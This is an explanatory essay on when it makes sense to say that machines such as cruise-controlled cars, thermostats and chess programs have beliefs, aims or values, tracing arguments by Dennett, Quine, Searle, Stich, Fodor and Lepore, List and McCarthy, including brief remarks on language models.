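# Attributing beliefs, aims and values to cars, thermostats and other artefacts

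## What is being claimed when a machine is said to want something

In the philosophy of mind, an attribution is a statement that something believes, wants, intends or values something. People often make attributions about one another, and almost as easily about artefacts. They might say that a vending machine wants another ten cents, or that a cash machine thinks an account is short because it does not yet know about this morning's deposit. Both examples come from *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an essay for general readers by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed for decades about how much such talk reveals about the machine. The dispute extends to AI systems that seem to value honesty, but it is easier to start with a car because engineers know exactly how the relevant part works.

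### One car, three descriptions

A driver sets the cruise control to 100 km/h. When the road begins to climb, the speed drops to 92 km/h and the throttle opens in proportion to the 8 km/h gap.

A physicist would describe the episode roughly like this. On the slope, part of the car's weight pulls it backwards, and the car slows. A sensor at the wheel then sends fewer pulses per second to a control circuit, which drives a small motor that turns the throttle plate. More air and fuel reach the cylinders, and the engine pushes harder. This description includes no speed that the car ought to have, and the figure of 100 appears in it only as a pattern of charge in a memory cell.

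An engineer can skip nearly all of that. Cruise control is a device for keeping the speed near a chosen value, and this one does so by a simple rule:

extra throttle = k × (set speed − measured speed)

If k is 3 percentage points of throttle for each km/h (an invented figure), a gap of 8 km/h adds 24 percentage points of throttle. Anyone who knows the rule can predict what the car will do without knowing what the controller is made of, as long as it works as designed.

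Then there is the passenger, who remarks that the car wants to get back to 100 and believes it is too slow. She may never have heard of a control circuit, yet she can work out that the engine will grow louder on the hill and quieter past the crest. Her prediction is slightly worse than the engineer's. Under a purely proportional rule the extra throttle vanishes when the gap does, so on a long, steady climb the car settles somewhat below 100 and stays there. A driver who wanted 100, and had power to spare, would press on. (Engineers usually cure the shortfall by adding a term that keeps growing for as long as the gap lasts.)

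The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these three methods of prediction the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. He based a theory of agency on the intentional stance.

### Intentionality, belief, aim and value

Intentionality is the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and mental states to represent or stand for things, properties and states of affairs. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, counts beliefs, desires and intentions as intentional states but excludes undirected anxiety, which is not about anything. Because the word suggests doing something "on purpose", CARTA's *Intentionality*, a short glossary entry, warns against confusing it with intention. A belief that it is raining in Paris has intentionality, even though having the belief is not something one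 does on purpose. Words and pictures can have it too, because people use them to convey what they think. The "92" on the dashboard is about the car's speed in this borrowed way, because people built the display and read it. It is harder to say whether the 92 inside the controller is about the speed in any other way.

A belief is a state with a content that can be true or false. Searle adds that it has conditions of satisfaction (what would have to be so for it to be true) and a direction of fit, which distinguishes beliefs from desires. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, whereas a desire that doesn't match is only unsatisfied, and the remedy is to change the world. A car's cruise control has a counterpart to each. If the measured speed differs from the real speed, the sensor is wrong, but if the set speed differs from the real speed, the throttle moves. This is probably why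 people find it easy to describe the car in terms of beliefs and desires. But Searle also expects real beliefs to be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant, and a speed reading of 92 is none of these.

An aim is a state of affairs towards which a system directs its behaviour, but what counts as directing is part of the dispute. If reliably returning to 100 after a disturbance is enough, the car has an aim. If the system must also grasp the state it is heading for, it is an open question whether the car has one.

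Valuing goes further than having an aim. Someone who values something believes it matters, and that belief guides their aims and can give them reason to criticise those aims. The driver chose 100 because she was late. When rain starts, she drops to 80 because she cares more about the people on the road than about being on time. The controller accepts either speed and has no means of judging it a bad idea.

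### Conforming to an instruction and following it

The driver also gave the car an instruction by pressing the button. Does the car follow it? A thing conforms to an instruction when it behaves as instructed, but an agent follows an instruction only if it understands it and acts as it does because of that understanding.

The American philosopher W. V. Quine drew a closely related distinction between fitting a rule and being guided by it. A rule fits behaviour if it describes the behaviour truly, and guides behaviour if it helps cause it. His standard for guiding is strict, since the person must also know the rule and be able to state it. A falling stone obeys the law of falling bodies only in the sense that the law fits its fall. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two systems of English grammar that have different rules but pick out exactly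 the same sentences as correct. Danish boys in one school learn English by one system, and boys in another school learn it by the other. They all end up sounding alike, so both systems fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only half of them.

By Quine's standard the car belongs with the stone, since it can state nothing. But the two differ in one respect. The car's memory stores the figure of 100, and a driver who changes it to 90 changes what the car does, whereas a stone contains no written law of fall that anyone could alter. The stored setting is therefore a cause of the car's behaviour, even though nothing in the car knows what the setting is for.

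Quine had considered another in-between case, the claim by the linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers that native speakers have rules of grammar implicitly in mind, which guide their speech although they cannot state them. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what observable difference there would be between speakers implicitly guided by different sets of rules that yield the same sentences. An engineer can answer that kind of question about the car by opening the controller and tracing which stored number moves the throttle. This identifies a cause, but it would take further argument to show that the cause amounts to understanding.

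### Four readings of one sentence

If the driver asks the passenger whether she meant it when she said the car wants to get back to 100, she could give at least four answers.

The passenger may say that she was speaking metaphorically. Searle takes this view of the door that "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell, and of the adding machine that "knows how" to add. He explains that "in artifacts we extend our own intentionality", meaning that tools serve human purposes, so people find it natural to apply the words for those purposes to them. On this reading, the passenger was talking indirectly about the driver, who does want to go at 100, and her sentence is false as a literal statement about the car.

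Or the passenger may call it a useful fiction, reasoning as if the car had the desire without believing that it does. This is an as-if attribution. McCarthy treats the cash machine in much the same way. A customer need not believe that the machine thinks there is no money in the account, but its designers made it act as if it thought so, and a customer who wants cash in future should treat it accordingly. A fiction is more useful than a metaphor because it lets the passenger ask what else the car would do if it wanted to go at 100, such as easing off on the way down, and then check whether it does.

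A third passenger, who has read some philosophy, holds that the sentence is true simply because the interpretation succeeds. Philosophers call this view interpretivism. It holds that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, with no further fact behind the interpretation. So two cars that would behave alike in all circumstances want the same things, whatever their controllers contain. Interpretivists disagree about how successful an interpretation must be, and the car may or may not meet the standard.

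Finally, she may mean it literally, in the same sense as she would of the driver. She is then claiming that the car has an inner state that is about a speed of 100 km/h and moves the car to act. Good predictions are at best evidence for this claim, and examining the car's mechanism could refute it. If a remote operator turned out to be working the throttle by hand, the desire would be the operator's. The literal reading has had serious defenders in the case of computers. Searle reports that Newell and Simon, two pioneers of AI, claimed that computers have exactly the kind of cognition humans have. He says he likes the straightforwardness of the claim, though he rejects it.

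In ordinary speech, people don't say which of these they mean. McCarthy quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control placed on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and let the bed go cold. The manufacturer put quotation marks around "think", and McCarthy says it could have left them off. The blanket and the warning would work just as well without them, but the quotation marks are the manufacturer's easiest way to deny that it meant the word literally.

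### The as-if move

People who conclude that a machine really has some aim often get there by a short piece of reasoning, which may be called the as-if move:

1. The system behaves as though it had the aim.
2. Describing the system as having the aim is useful.
3. So the system has the aim, in the sense that matters.

With an impressive system in mind, this can seem like plain good sense. If an AI assistant regularly corrects its own errors and declines to write falsehoods, and if people who assume that it aims at honesty predict it well, then it may look like stubbornness to go on insisting that it has no such aim. But nothing in the steps mentions intelligence, language or learning, and so they apply to the car word for word:

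1. The car behaves as though it had the aim of getting back to 100 km/h.
2. Describing the car as having that aim is useful.
3. So the car has that aim, in the sense that matters.

The first step is true, as anyone can check on the next hill. The description is also useful, at least to some people. McCarthy accepts anthropomorphism, or ascribing human characteristics to things that are not human, when it conveys something that nothing else would convey as conveniently. "It's trying to get back to 100" meets that condition for a passenger alarmed by the noise of the engine, but probably not for the engineer, who has the formula.

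The phrase "in the sense that matters" is ambiguous. If it means the sense that matters for anticipating the noise of the engine, the conclusion adds little to the claim that the attribution is useful. But it could also mean the sense that matters for whether the car itself is someone to thank, blame or pity. The conclusion then goes far beyond usefulness, and neither of the earlier steps addresses that question.

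### The charge of proving too much

Many people will take the conclusion about the car as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning. Their objection is that the argument proves too much, meaning that if it were good, it would also establish something plainly false. Slate Star Codex's blog post *Proving Too Much* (2013) gives the example of someone who argues that nobody can be an atheist, because it is impossible to disprove the existence of God. It is equally impossible to disprove the existence of Bigfoot, so by the same argument nobody could disbelieve in Bigfoot. This reply removes one argument for believing in God but does not show that God doesn't exist. Similarly, if the as-if move fails for the car, an AI system might still have aims, but people who think it does would need another argument or a better version of this one.

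The charge that an argument proves too much does not by itself show what is wrong with the argument. Mizrahi (2013) argues in *On Proving Too Much* that people who make the charge may mean at least three different things. One of his examples is the monk Gaunilo's reply to Anselm. Anselm had argued that God is by definition the greatest conceivable being, that existing is greater than not existing, and that God therefore exists. Gaunilo used the same reasoning to "prove" that a perfect island exists. According to Mizrahi, a critic can infer from this that one of Anselm's premises is false, that the form of his argument is invalid, or only that his premises give inconclusive support for his conclusion.

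Each of these diagnoses can be applied to the as-if move, which concludes that a car has an aim because it behaves as though it had one and people find it useful to describe it that way. The obvious way to make the argument valid is to add a general premise that anything meeting those two conditions has the aim. If the car nevertheless lacks the aim, the general premise must be false, since the car meets both conditions. A critic who doesn't add that premise will say instead that the argument is invalid, because its premises are true and its conclusion is false. The remaining diagnosis is milder. Behaviour and usefulness may only ever have been evidence of an aim, and the car shows that a machine can supply some of that evidence without having the aim. On this view, richer behaviour could still count for more.

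Mizrahi is rather quick to infer from a false premise in Gaunilo's argument that Anselm's must also contain one. The false premise could be one about islands that has no bearing on God. The comparison with the car is safer in this respect because both arguments use the same general premise, word for word.

The charge works only if the conclusion about the car is plainly false. Gilbart's *Logic for the Million* (1857), a Victorian logic manual that Mizrahi quotes, describes the fault as proving further points that neither party to the dispute admits, but here one party may well admit the point. Anyone who treats the car's aim as a useful fiction can grant it easily, because they are claiming so little. An interpretivist can grant it too, or can raise the standard of usefulness until the car falls short, but must then say where the new standard lies and why. The charge is strongest against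 people who establish usefulness with the fiction in mind and then take the conclusion literally. Even they can answer it by accepting that the car, in its very limited way, does want to get back to 100. Searle regards a theory with that consequence as refuted, whereas McCarthy was willing to say that even an electric blanket thinks.

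## The intentional stance as an account of agency

The best-known version of interpretivism began when Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asked how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He considered the physical, design and intentional stances in turn. At the time he claimed only that it is useful to treat such a machine as if it had beliefs and desires. Ten years later he argued that anything for which this treatment works well enough really does have them.

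### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who takes the physical stance works from the computer's physical state and the laws of nature. She would trace the electrical effects of her move through every component until the machine printed a reply. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", though one that would work in principle. People more sensibly take the physical stance to predict that a branch will break under snow, or that an unplugged computer will do nothing. They can predict a malfunction only from this stance, because taking the others means assuming that nothing is broken.

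From the design stance, the player ignores the computer's materials and assumes that each part will work as designed. If she has the program, she can work out the move by following its instructions by hand. A radio engineer does much the same with a wiring diagram, in which every resistor and transistor has a function. The description of the design can be detailed or rough. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, points out that almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the outside, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But the prediction holds only while the clock works as its makers intended, and predicting what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium requires a return to physics.

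By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their own designers to predict from their design. A player's best hope was to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. This approach, the intentional stance, assumes that the machine works and is well designed, so that it will "choose" the most rational move. "Rational" here means only that the move suits the goal of winning, given the rules and the information the computer has. The player may be wrong about any of these, and a weakness in the program can make her prediction wrong even if every part works.

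The same person can take different stances toward the computer at different times, treating it as a rational opponent during the game, as a designed system when she rewrites its program, and as a physical object when she repairs it.

### From beliefs and desires to a move

Dennett gives the procedure for the intentional stance in four steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given where it is and what it is for.
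3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict the act that would best serve those desires if those beliefs were true.

Dennett's rule is that a thing ought to believe every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach. A guest at a party could easily count the people wearing glasses, but she normally forms no belief about the number, because it doesn't interest her. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool also has true beliefs, such as that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. To work out which desires the thing ought to have, the interpreter starts with basic ones such as survival, food and comfort, and adds desires for whatever it believes to be the best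 means to them. She assumes perfect rationality at first and lowers her estimate when the facts require it.

Suppose that a player leaves her knight where the computer could capture it. The computer has the whole position in memory and can search some way ahead, so it ought to believe that it will lose a rook a few moves later if it captures the knight. Its goal is to win, so it ought to want to keep the rook, which is worth more than a knight. A rational agent with that belief and desire would leave the knight alone, so the player can predict that the computer will do so without having read its program. If she learns that it looks only two moves ahead, and her trap takes four, she must stop attributing the belief about the rook to it, and she will then expect it to take the knight.

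Predictions from the intentional stance are rarely so definite. In a typical chess position, a great many moves are legal, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. A player may be unable to tell which of these the computer will choose, but she has still ruled out most of the legal moves.

Dennett thinks that we change only the words if we avoid talk of belief and say that the computer merely stores information and has goal settings. Someone who owns an encyclopedia in a language he can't read possesses the information in it, in a sense, but the computer must possess information in a stronger sense, because it uses the information to pick a move. He regards that kind of possession as already close to belief.

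### A handy description or a true one

At first Dennett set aside the question of whether the computer really has beliefs. His definition of an intentional system required only that people can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He wrote that they could call these "belief-analogues" instead and make the same predictions. A passenger who treats her car's desire to get back to 100 km/h as a useful fiction can accept all of this.

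By 1981 he had committed himself to much more. An intentional system was now anything whose behaviour people can reliably and extensively predict from the intentional stance, and Dennett held that any such system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Put exactly, the strong claim is this:

- A thing is a believer if and only if its behaviour is reliably and extensively predictable from the intentional stance.
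- It believes a particular proposition, p, if and only if p is among its beliefs on the most predictive interpretation.

He says this is "all there is" to believing something. There is no further fact, such as a sentence-like record in the head, whose absence could make the best interpretation false.

If the strong claim is right, the as-if move needs little change, because Dennett thinks a useful description differs from a true one only in degree. He does ask for more than convenience, since the description must yield many reliable predictions. He also excludes a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is, because nobody can predict anything new from the attribution. But he draws no line between clams and human beings, and says the strategy also works on thermostats, apple trees and even lightning. He admits that some of these cases are metaphors or worse, but thinks it would be hopeless to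 try to separate the things that really have beliefs from those that people merely find it handy to treat that way. He sees differences of degree instead, and expects a thermostat with many more senses and abilities to have beliefs with more definite content.

In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) reads Dennett more cautiously, as claiming that every believer is an intentional system but some intentional systems are not believers. This reading is hard to square with "all there is", but beim Graben's main example is a good test of the strong claim. The physicists Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres gathered into snake-like chains, some of which swam about, picked up loose spheres and went faster as they grew. People who watch the videos find it hard not to see hungry predators, although beim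 Graben reports that physicists understand the forces completely. But the snakes also swim erratically. Someone who attributes hunger to them can predict that they will pick up more spheres, but not much about where they will go next. These predictions are probably too limited to make the snakes believers by the 1981 standard.

### Why belief is not a matter of taste

Dennett holds that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it would succeed if they did is an objective fact. This is his answer to a worry about making belief depend on the stance's success. An engineer can predict a thermostat from its wiring, while her neighbour finds it easier to think of it as wanting the room warm, so the thermostat might seem to be a believer for the neighbour but not for the engineer. Dennett finds that result intolerable, but admits that he had sometimes invited it.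 In 1971 he had written that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a harder version of the problem. In it, Martians understand human beings as well as engineers understand thermostats. By calculating the motion of every particle on Wall Street, they can predict days ahead what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They have no need to treat anybody as having beliefs. Does it follow that, from the Martians' point of view, people are not believers?

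Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But the stockbroker could have moved his fingers differently or used other words, or somebody else could have placed the order, and the market would have carried on the same way. A Martian who doesn't see that all these movements are ways of ordering 500 shares has no general way to say which changes would have mattered, and can only run the whole calculation again for each one.

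Dennett also imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone and hear from her replies that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop on the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to chart the car's whole route, including its braking at a junction to avoid a collision. The Earthling's success with so little information would look like magic to the Martian.

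Dennett notices a flaw in the story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats her as someone who makes predictions and wants to win, so he has the concepts of belief and desire and has applied them to at least one human being. Dennett concludes that no creature that predicts and communicates could do without the intentional stance altogether. This seems right, but it concerns how the Martian must think, and a sceptic could still say that the pattern the Martian overlooked is only a convenient summary of the particles.

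### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, offers a test of whether a pattern is real that does not mention minds. He printed six rectangles, each made of ten rows of ninety black or white dots. One program produced them all by alternating ten black dots with ten white along each row, starting with black, which gives five black bars. It also changed some of the dots at random. In one rectangle the bars are almost perfect, while in another the program changed so many dots that nobody could tell the result from pure noise.

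Anyone can transmit a rectangle of dots exactly by listing the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits. A shorter message is possible only if the dots have some regularity. Dennett borrows this idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, and proposes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found it.

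Some rough arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that it takes 60 bits to state the rule for the bars and 10 bits to give the position of each dot that breaks it (10 bits are enough to number 1,024 dots). If nine dots are wrong, the description takes

60 + (9 × 10) = 150 bits,

which is a large saving. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the same method takes

60 + (225 × 10) = 2,310 bits,

and the plain list is better. The bars are still a real pattern, however, because there are cleverer codes. One that exploits the fact that only a quarter of the dots are wrong needs about 730 bits for the exceptions, so the total still comes to less than 900. If half the dots are wrong, no code of this kind saves anything and the pattern has gone.

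The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines that Jones bets on the next dot using a simple rule and accepts frequent errors, while Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. Brown is wrong less often but has to work harder for each bet. If both get rich, both patterns are real. Dennett thinks that people who predict one another from beliefs and desires likewise accept some errors to save an enormous amount of effort.

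To show how large the saving can be, he uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of square cells. A cell is on at the next tick if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, or if it is already on and two of them are. Otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the grid perfectly. Mathematicians have proved that the small shapes that travel across the grid could make up a general-purpose computer, which could then play chess against itself. By one estimate the machine would take about ten trillion cells, and a screen showing it with millimetre-wide cells would be three kilometres across. An observer could calculate White's next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or she could take the intentional stance and ask what White's best move is. The intentional stance is quicker but will sometimes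 fail, because the program plays imperfectly or because stray debris drifts in and breaks the machine.

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract points that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but which are useful in physics because they help to represent real forces. Jerry Fodor thinks beliefs are real only if the pattern in people's behaviour comes from a matching pattern in the brain, written in a kind of inner language. Richard Rorty thinks the pattern exists only in the observer's interpretation, and Paul Churchland denies that there are beliefs at all. Dennett argues against Fodor that many small processes shaped by selection could produce behaviour that approximates a good rule without any of them containing the rule, much as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics. As a mild realist, he also holds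 that when two interpretations predict a person's behaviour equally well, as may happen in self-deception, there is no further fact about which set of beliefs the person has.

This does not fully support the strong claim. An intentional description that compresses and predicts behaviour picks up something in the world and not just in the observer. But the black bars are a real pattern too, and nobody thinks they have beliefs. To conclude that the beliefs are real, one must also accept that believing is just being predictable by an intentional description. Dennett says he is trying to show only that his doctrine is quite possibly right.

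### Stich on irrational people

Dennett's interpreter attributes the beliefs and desires that a thing ought to have. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objects that people often don't have the beliefs and desires they ought to. An astronaut who can see a nearby asteroid through his window forgets to allow for its gravity and sends his craft into a spin. He knew the asteroid was there but failed to draw the conclusion. This is an ordinary explanation of a mistake, but it makes no sense as a description of an ideally rational agent, who believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The same problem arises with desires. A man with a chocolate allergy knows that one bar will give him a week of painful hives, but he buys it anyway because he wants it.

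Dennett wrote that when a prediction about someone fails, people first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different priorities, and question his rationality only later. Stich thinks this is wrong. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet very good at sums, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or is out to steal two cents.

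A more promising reply is to start from ideal rationality and then subtract whatever weaknesses of memory and reasoning people have. Dennett had misgivings about this, and compared it to adding a rule to chess that counts a game as legal despite a few illegal moves. He later accepted that people learn a good deal about one another's failings from experience, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality. Stich prefers this reply but sees no need for the framework. In his view, people attribute a belief by comparing the other person's state with one they might be in themselves. That would explain why they can easily attribute beliefs to someone who makes familiar mistakes, but not to someone whose thinking is too strange.

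Stich also doubts that anyone knows what most things ought to believe, for example whether a frog ought to believe that there is an insect to its right or only that there is food there. Natural selection does not settle such questions, because it can favour false beliefs. An animal that falls ill once after eating something, and then treats all similar food as poisonous, may be wrong about most of it but live longer as a result.

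Stich has a good case against any theory that requires perfect rationality, but in 1981 Dennett treated perfect rationality only as a starting point. A chess player who knows that a program overlooks long traps can still predict its moves from its goals and from what it does notice. The program has to be rational enough for useful predictions to come out true. This reply leaves no sharp standard for an intentional system, since nobody can say in advance how much irrationality would disqualify one.

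Another of Stich's arguments is harder to answer. Dennett had conceded that people's views about who is a believer would be upset if they discovered that some "people" were organic puppets controlled remotely from Mars. But the discovery would not make the puppets any less predictable from the intentional stance. If it affects who counts as a believer, as Stich agrees it does, belief must depend on something besides predictability.

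### Fodor and Lepore on prediction without rationality

Dennett insisted on the framework because he thought an interpreter couldn't predict anything without it. Unless she supposes that a thing believes what follows from its other beliefs, he argued, she can't rule out that it will do something utterly stupid. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, answer that she can rule this out from experience. If a chess player keeps falling for knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, his opponent can predict that he will fall for the next one without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Anyone can predict that the Moon will look larger to a stranger when it is near the horizon, though psychologists are not sure why it does. A customer who has never worked out whether delivering the newspaper is the newsboy's best option still expects it tomorrow,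 because he reliably does what he intends to do.

These predictions mention what people see, intend or fail to notice, so they belong to the intentional stance, but they rest on regularities among mental states. If there are enough laws of this kind, people can be predictable however irrational they are. Fodor and Lepore conclude that Dennett has given no good reason to prefer interpretivism to a plain realism about beliefs.

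Dennett had already addressed such cases in a footnote that Stich quotes. He describes predictions of lapses in chess as loose guesses from experience, and suggests that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up restating them from the design or physical stance. This is unpersuasive, since psychologists might instead support them with better laws about attention and memory. Dennett has a stronger reply. He asks what would happen if the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Nobody has seen this happen, but anyone can predict that the President would relieve him of his duties, that there would be investigations, and that newspapers would run editorials. People work this out by asking what each person involved would believe and want.

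Fodor and Lepore could say that such reasoning relies on very general laws, such as that people usually do what they intend. But someone still has to work out what the President would intend, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what would make sense for him. So the assumption of rationality seems dispensable when there is a record of past behaviour to rely on, but much less so when the situation is new.

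### Good explanation as evidence of agency

The philosopher Christian List keeps much of Dennett's method but drops the strong claim. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024, revised March 2025), he treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what being an agent consists in. A driving licence, for example, is evidence that its holder can drive, but it is not the ability itself. Physicists can explain a great deal by assuming that there is gravity, and this is evidence that gravity exists. Similarly, if the best explanation of a system's behaviour has to treat it as an agent, there is reason to think that it is one.

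By an agent, List means something that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. A critic might say that an AI system is only an algorithm and has no room for such states. List replies that one system can have correct descriptions at several levels. A person is also a biological mechanism, but nobody could explain how she votes by describing her neurons one at a time. To find the level at which the causes of an action lie, he asks which state makes the difference to it. A state does so if it meets two conditions:

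- Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
- With that state, the agent would also have performed it in other, similar circumstances.

List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee meets both conditions for being a cause of his raised arm. The exact state of his brain at that moment does not, because he would also have raised his arm if that state had been slightly different.

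List applies the same approach to large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. Sceptics say these systems merely produce words that fit their input statistically, and point out that their answers may be inconsistent across prompts. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict text might acquire beliefs as a by-product, because an accurate map of the world would help it predict. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found units inside language models that reliably encode places and dates. If predictability is all there is to belief, such findings can help to explain why the intentional stance works but cannot show that its best interpretation is wrong. If predictability is only evidence of belief, researchers who look inside a system may find reasons to accept or reject what its behaviour suggests.

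List's approach also gives a plausible answer about the car on the hill. The engineer's formula predicts the throttle more accurately than talk of desires does, and it is hardly more complicated, so the best explanation doesn't need a desire. The best explanation is harder to identify for a complex machine, because List wants explanations to fit the evidence, be informative and be economical, and these aims can conflict. A complete trace of a chess program's calculations explains its move in more detail than saying that it wanted to keep its rook. But the second explanation is much shorter, and it covers every other program that would have left the knight alone for the same reason.

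## McCarthy's case for ascribing beliefs to simple machines

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) attributes three beliefs to a thermostat, partly, he admits, to provoke people who think such talk is sloppy. He concedes that anyone can understand how a thermostat works without talking about beliefs. Similarly, an engineer who has a formula for a car's throttle doesn't need to suppose that the car wants anything.

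McCarthy's main reason came from his work in AI. He wanted to write programs that could get information and help from people and other machines. A program that plans a trip has to work out what a travel agent and an airline's reservation computer know. So he needed rules for attributing knowledge that covered machines as well as people. Dennett had already argued in 1971 that people may treat a machine as having beliefs. McCarthy agreed, but cared more about which beliefs to attribute to which machine.

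### Legitimate and useful attributions

For McCarthy, an attribution is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it expresses about a person. It is useful when it helps people understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. An attribution can therefore be legitimate but nearly useless, which is roughly his view of the thermostat's beliefs. Dennett's 1981 theory does not allow this, because on that theory something is a believer because attributing beliefs to it successfully predicts its behaviour. McCarthy also doubts that mental terms are ever logically necessary, even for describing people.

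McCarthy attributes mental qualities one at a time. The machines of his day had what he called "rather varied little minds", and a quality that suited one might not suit another. He refuses even to discuss the objection that a machine can't have any mental qualities unless it also does some further thing. His reason, given in an early draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, is that if people include most of the qualities of the human mind in their definition of "mind", they will conclude that no present machine has one, and will then lose the help that everyday psychology could give them in understanding machines.

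McCarthy readily ascribed beliefs to machines, but he was strict about which ones. He thought Dennett credited chess computers with too much. In his view, the programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. None could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn and that White might cramp Black's position by attacking it. Nor did he think a program believes a law of logic merely because it uses the law to draw conclusions. To believe the law, it would need a language that can express sentences about sentences. In other respects he thought Dennett demanded too much. In notes on Dennett, McCarthy (1979) complained that requiring a complete set of beliefs and goals was like starting the number system at 2 to convince people who doubt that numbers make sense.

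McCarthy holds that attributing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines whose structure people know, but most useful for things whose structure they hardly know. Anyone can check which physical state of a thermostat goes with which belief, but ascribing beliefs to it tells people little that they couldn't learn from the wiring. With a stranger's program, the matching is harder to check, but ascribing beliefs tells people more. McCarthy (1983) explains in *Notes on article for Psychology Today* that he still began with the easy cases because belief would always remain mysterious if people spoke of it only where they had no other way to express what they knew.

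### Why the full program listing is not enough

Suppose that someone has the complete listing of a program. In principle she can find out what it will do in any environment by simulating both, without using the concept of belief. McCarthy gives six reasons why she might want the concept anyway:

1. The listing doesn't show what state the program is in at the moment, and what she can find out about that state may be easiest to express as a belief or goal.
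2. The simulation might run a billion times too slowly, or she might not know enough about the environment to start it.
3. Beliefs can support general statements about the program's behaviour that no finite number of simulations would establish.
4. A set of beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
5. The designer probably had something like those beliefs and goals in mind, so they help in finding faults.
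6. They may be the best way to say how this program differs from another.

The fifth reason matters most in his example of a time-sharing system, a large program that divides one computer among many users. People often maintain such a system for years after its original programmers have left. When a user complains that the system won't run his job, the maintainer can ask whether it believes that he doesn't want the job run, has just had a turn, or has used up his quota. She can often test these guesses with little knowledge of how the program works, and look at the code only to find out how the false belief arose.

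McCarthy says that all six reasons come from limits on what people can know and calculate, so Nozick's Martians, who can calculate everything, might have no use for ascribing beliefs. He also gives an example in which even complete knowledge of physics isn't enough. Robots made of cells in the Game of Life know the rule of their world and exactly how it began. They can simulate its history, but the simulation runs more slowly than the world itself, so it never catches up with the present. No general shortcut is possible, because a robot that had one could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claims that to compete or cooperate with the others, a robot would have to assume that they do what they believe will achieve their goals, though he admits that he has no idea how to prove this. The argument applies to people, who are also inside the world they predict, but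 not to the Martians, who calculate from outside it.

### Concepts that belong to an approximate theory

McCarthy thought philosophers had trouble defining mental terms because their methods of definition were too weak, and he proposed two other methods. The first defines a concept relative to an approximate theory. Physicists define most of their concepts as parts of a theory, and they accept or reject the theory as a whole. McCarthy treated belief and intention similarly, but added that such a concept has meaning only within its theory and can't be more precise than the theory allows.

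In his notation, T is a detailed theory of the world, with states s, and T′ is a rougher theory, with states s′. The formula atp(s, T′) means that the rough theory applies when the world is in state s, and corr(s, s′) means that s′ corresponds to s. Two conditions connect the theories:

∀s (atp(s, T′) → ∃s′ corr(s, s′))

∀s ∀s′ (corr(s, s′) → f(s) = f′(s′))

The first means that whenever the rough theory applies, one of its states corresponds to the state of the world. The second means that the theories then agree about any quantity f they share. But T′ may also contain quantities that match nothing in T, and the ones that interest McCarthy involve claims about what would have happened otherwise. He wants to call a machine's output a deliberate action if the output would have been different had the machine's intentions been different.

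The car on the hill shows why claims about what would have happened need a theory. By the engineer's rule, a car set to 100 km/h and travelling at 92 gets 24 extra percentage points of throttle. If the set speed had been 95, it would have got 9. The rule treats the set speed and the actual speed as separate quantities, so one can change the first and keep the second at 92, even though a real car set to 95 might have reached the hill more slowly. In McCarthy's own example, two ski instructors disagree about whether a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees. They settle the matter by watching a film, which they can do because they share a theory of skiing.

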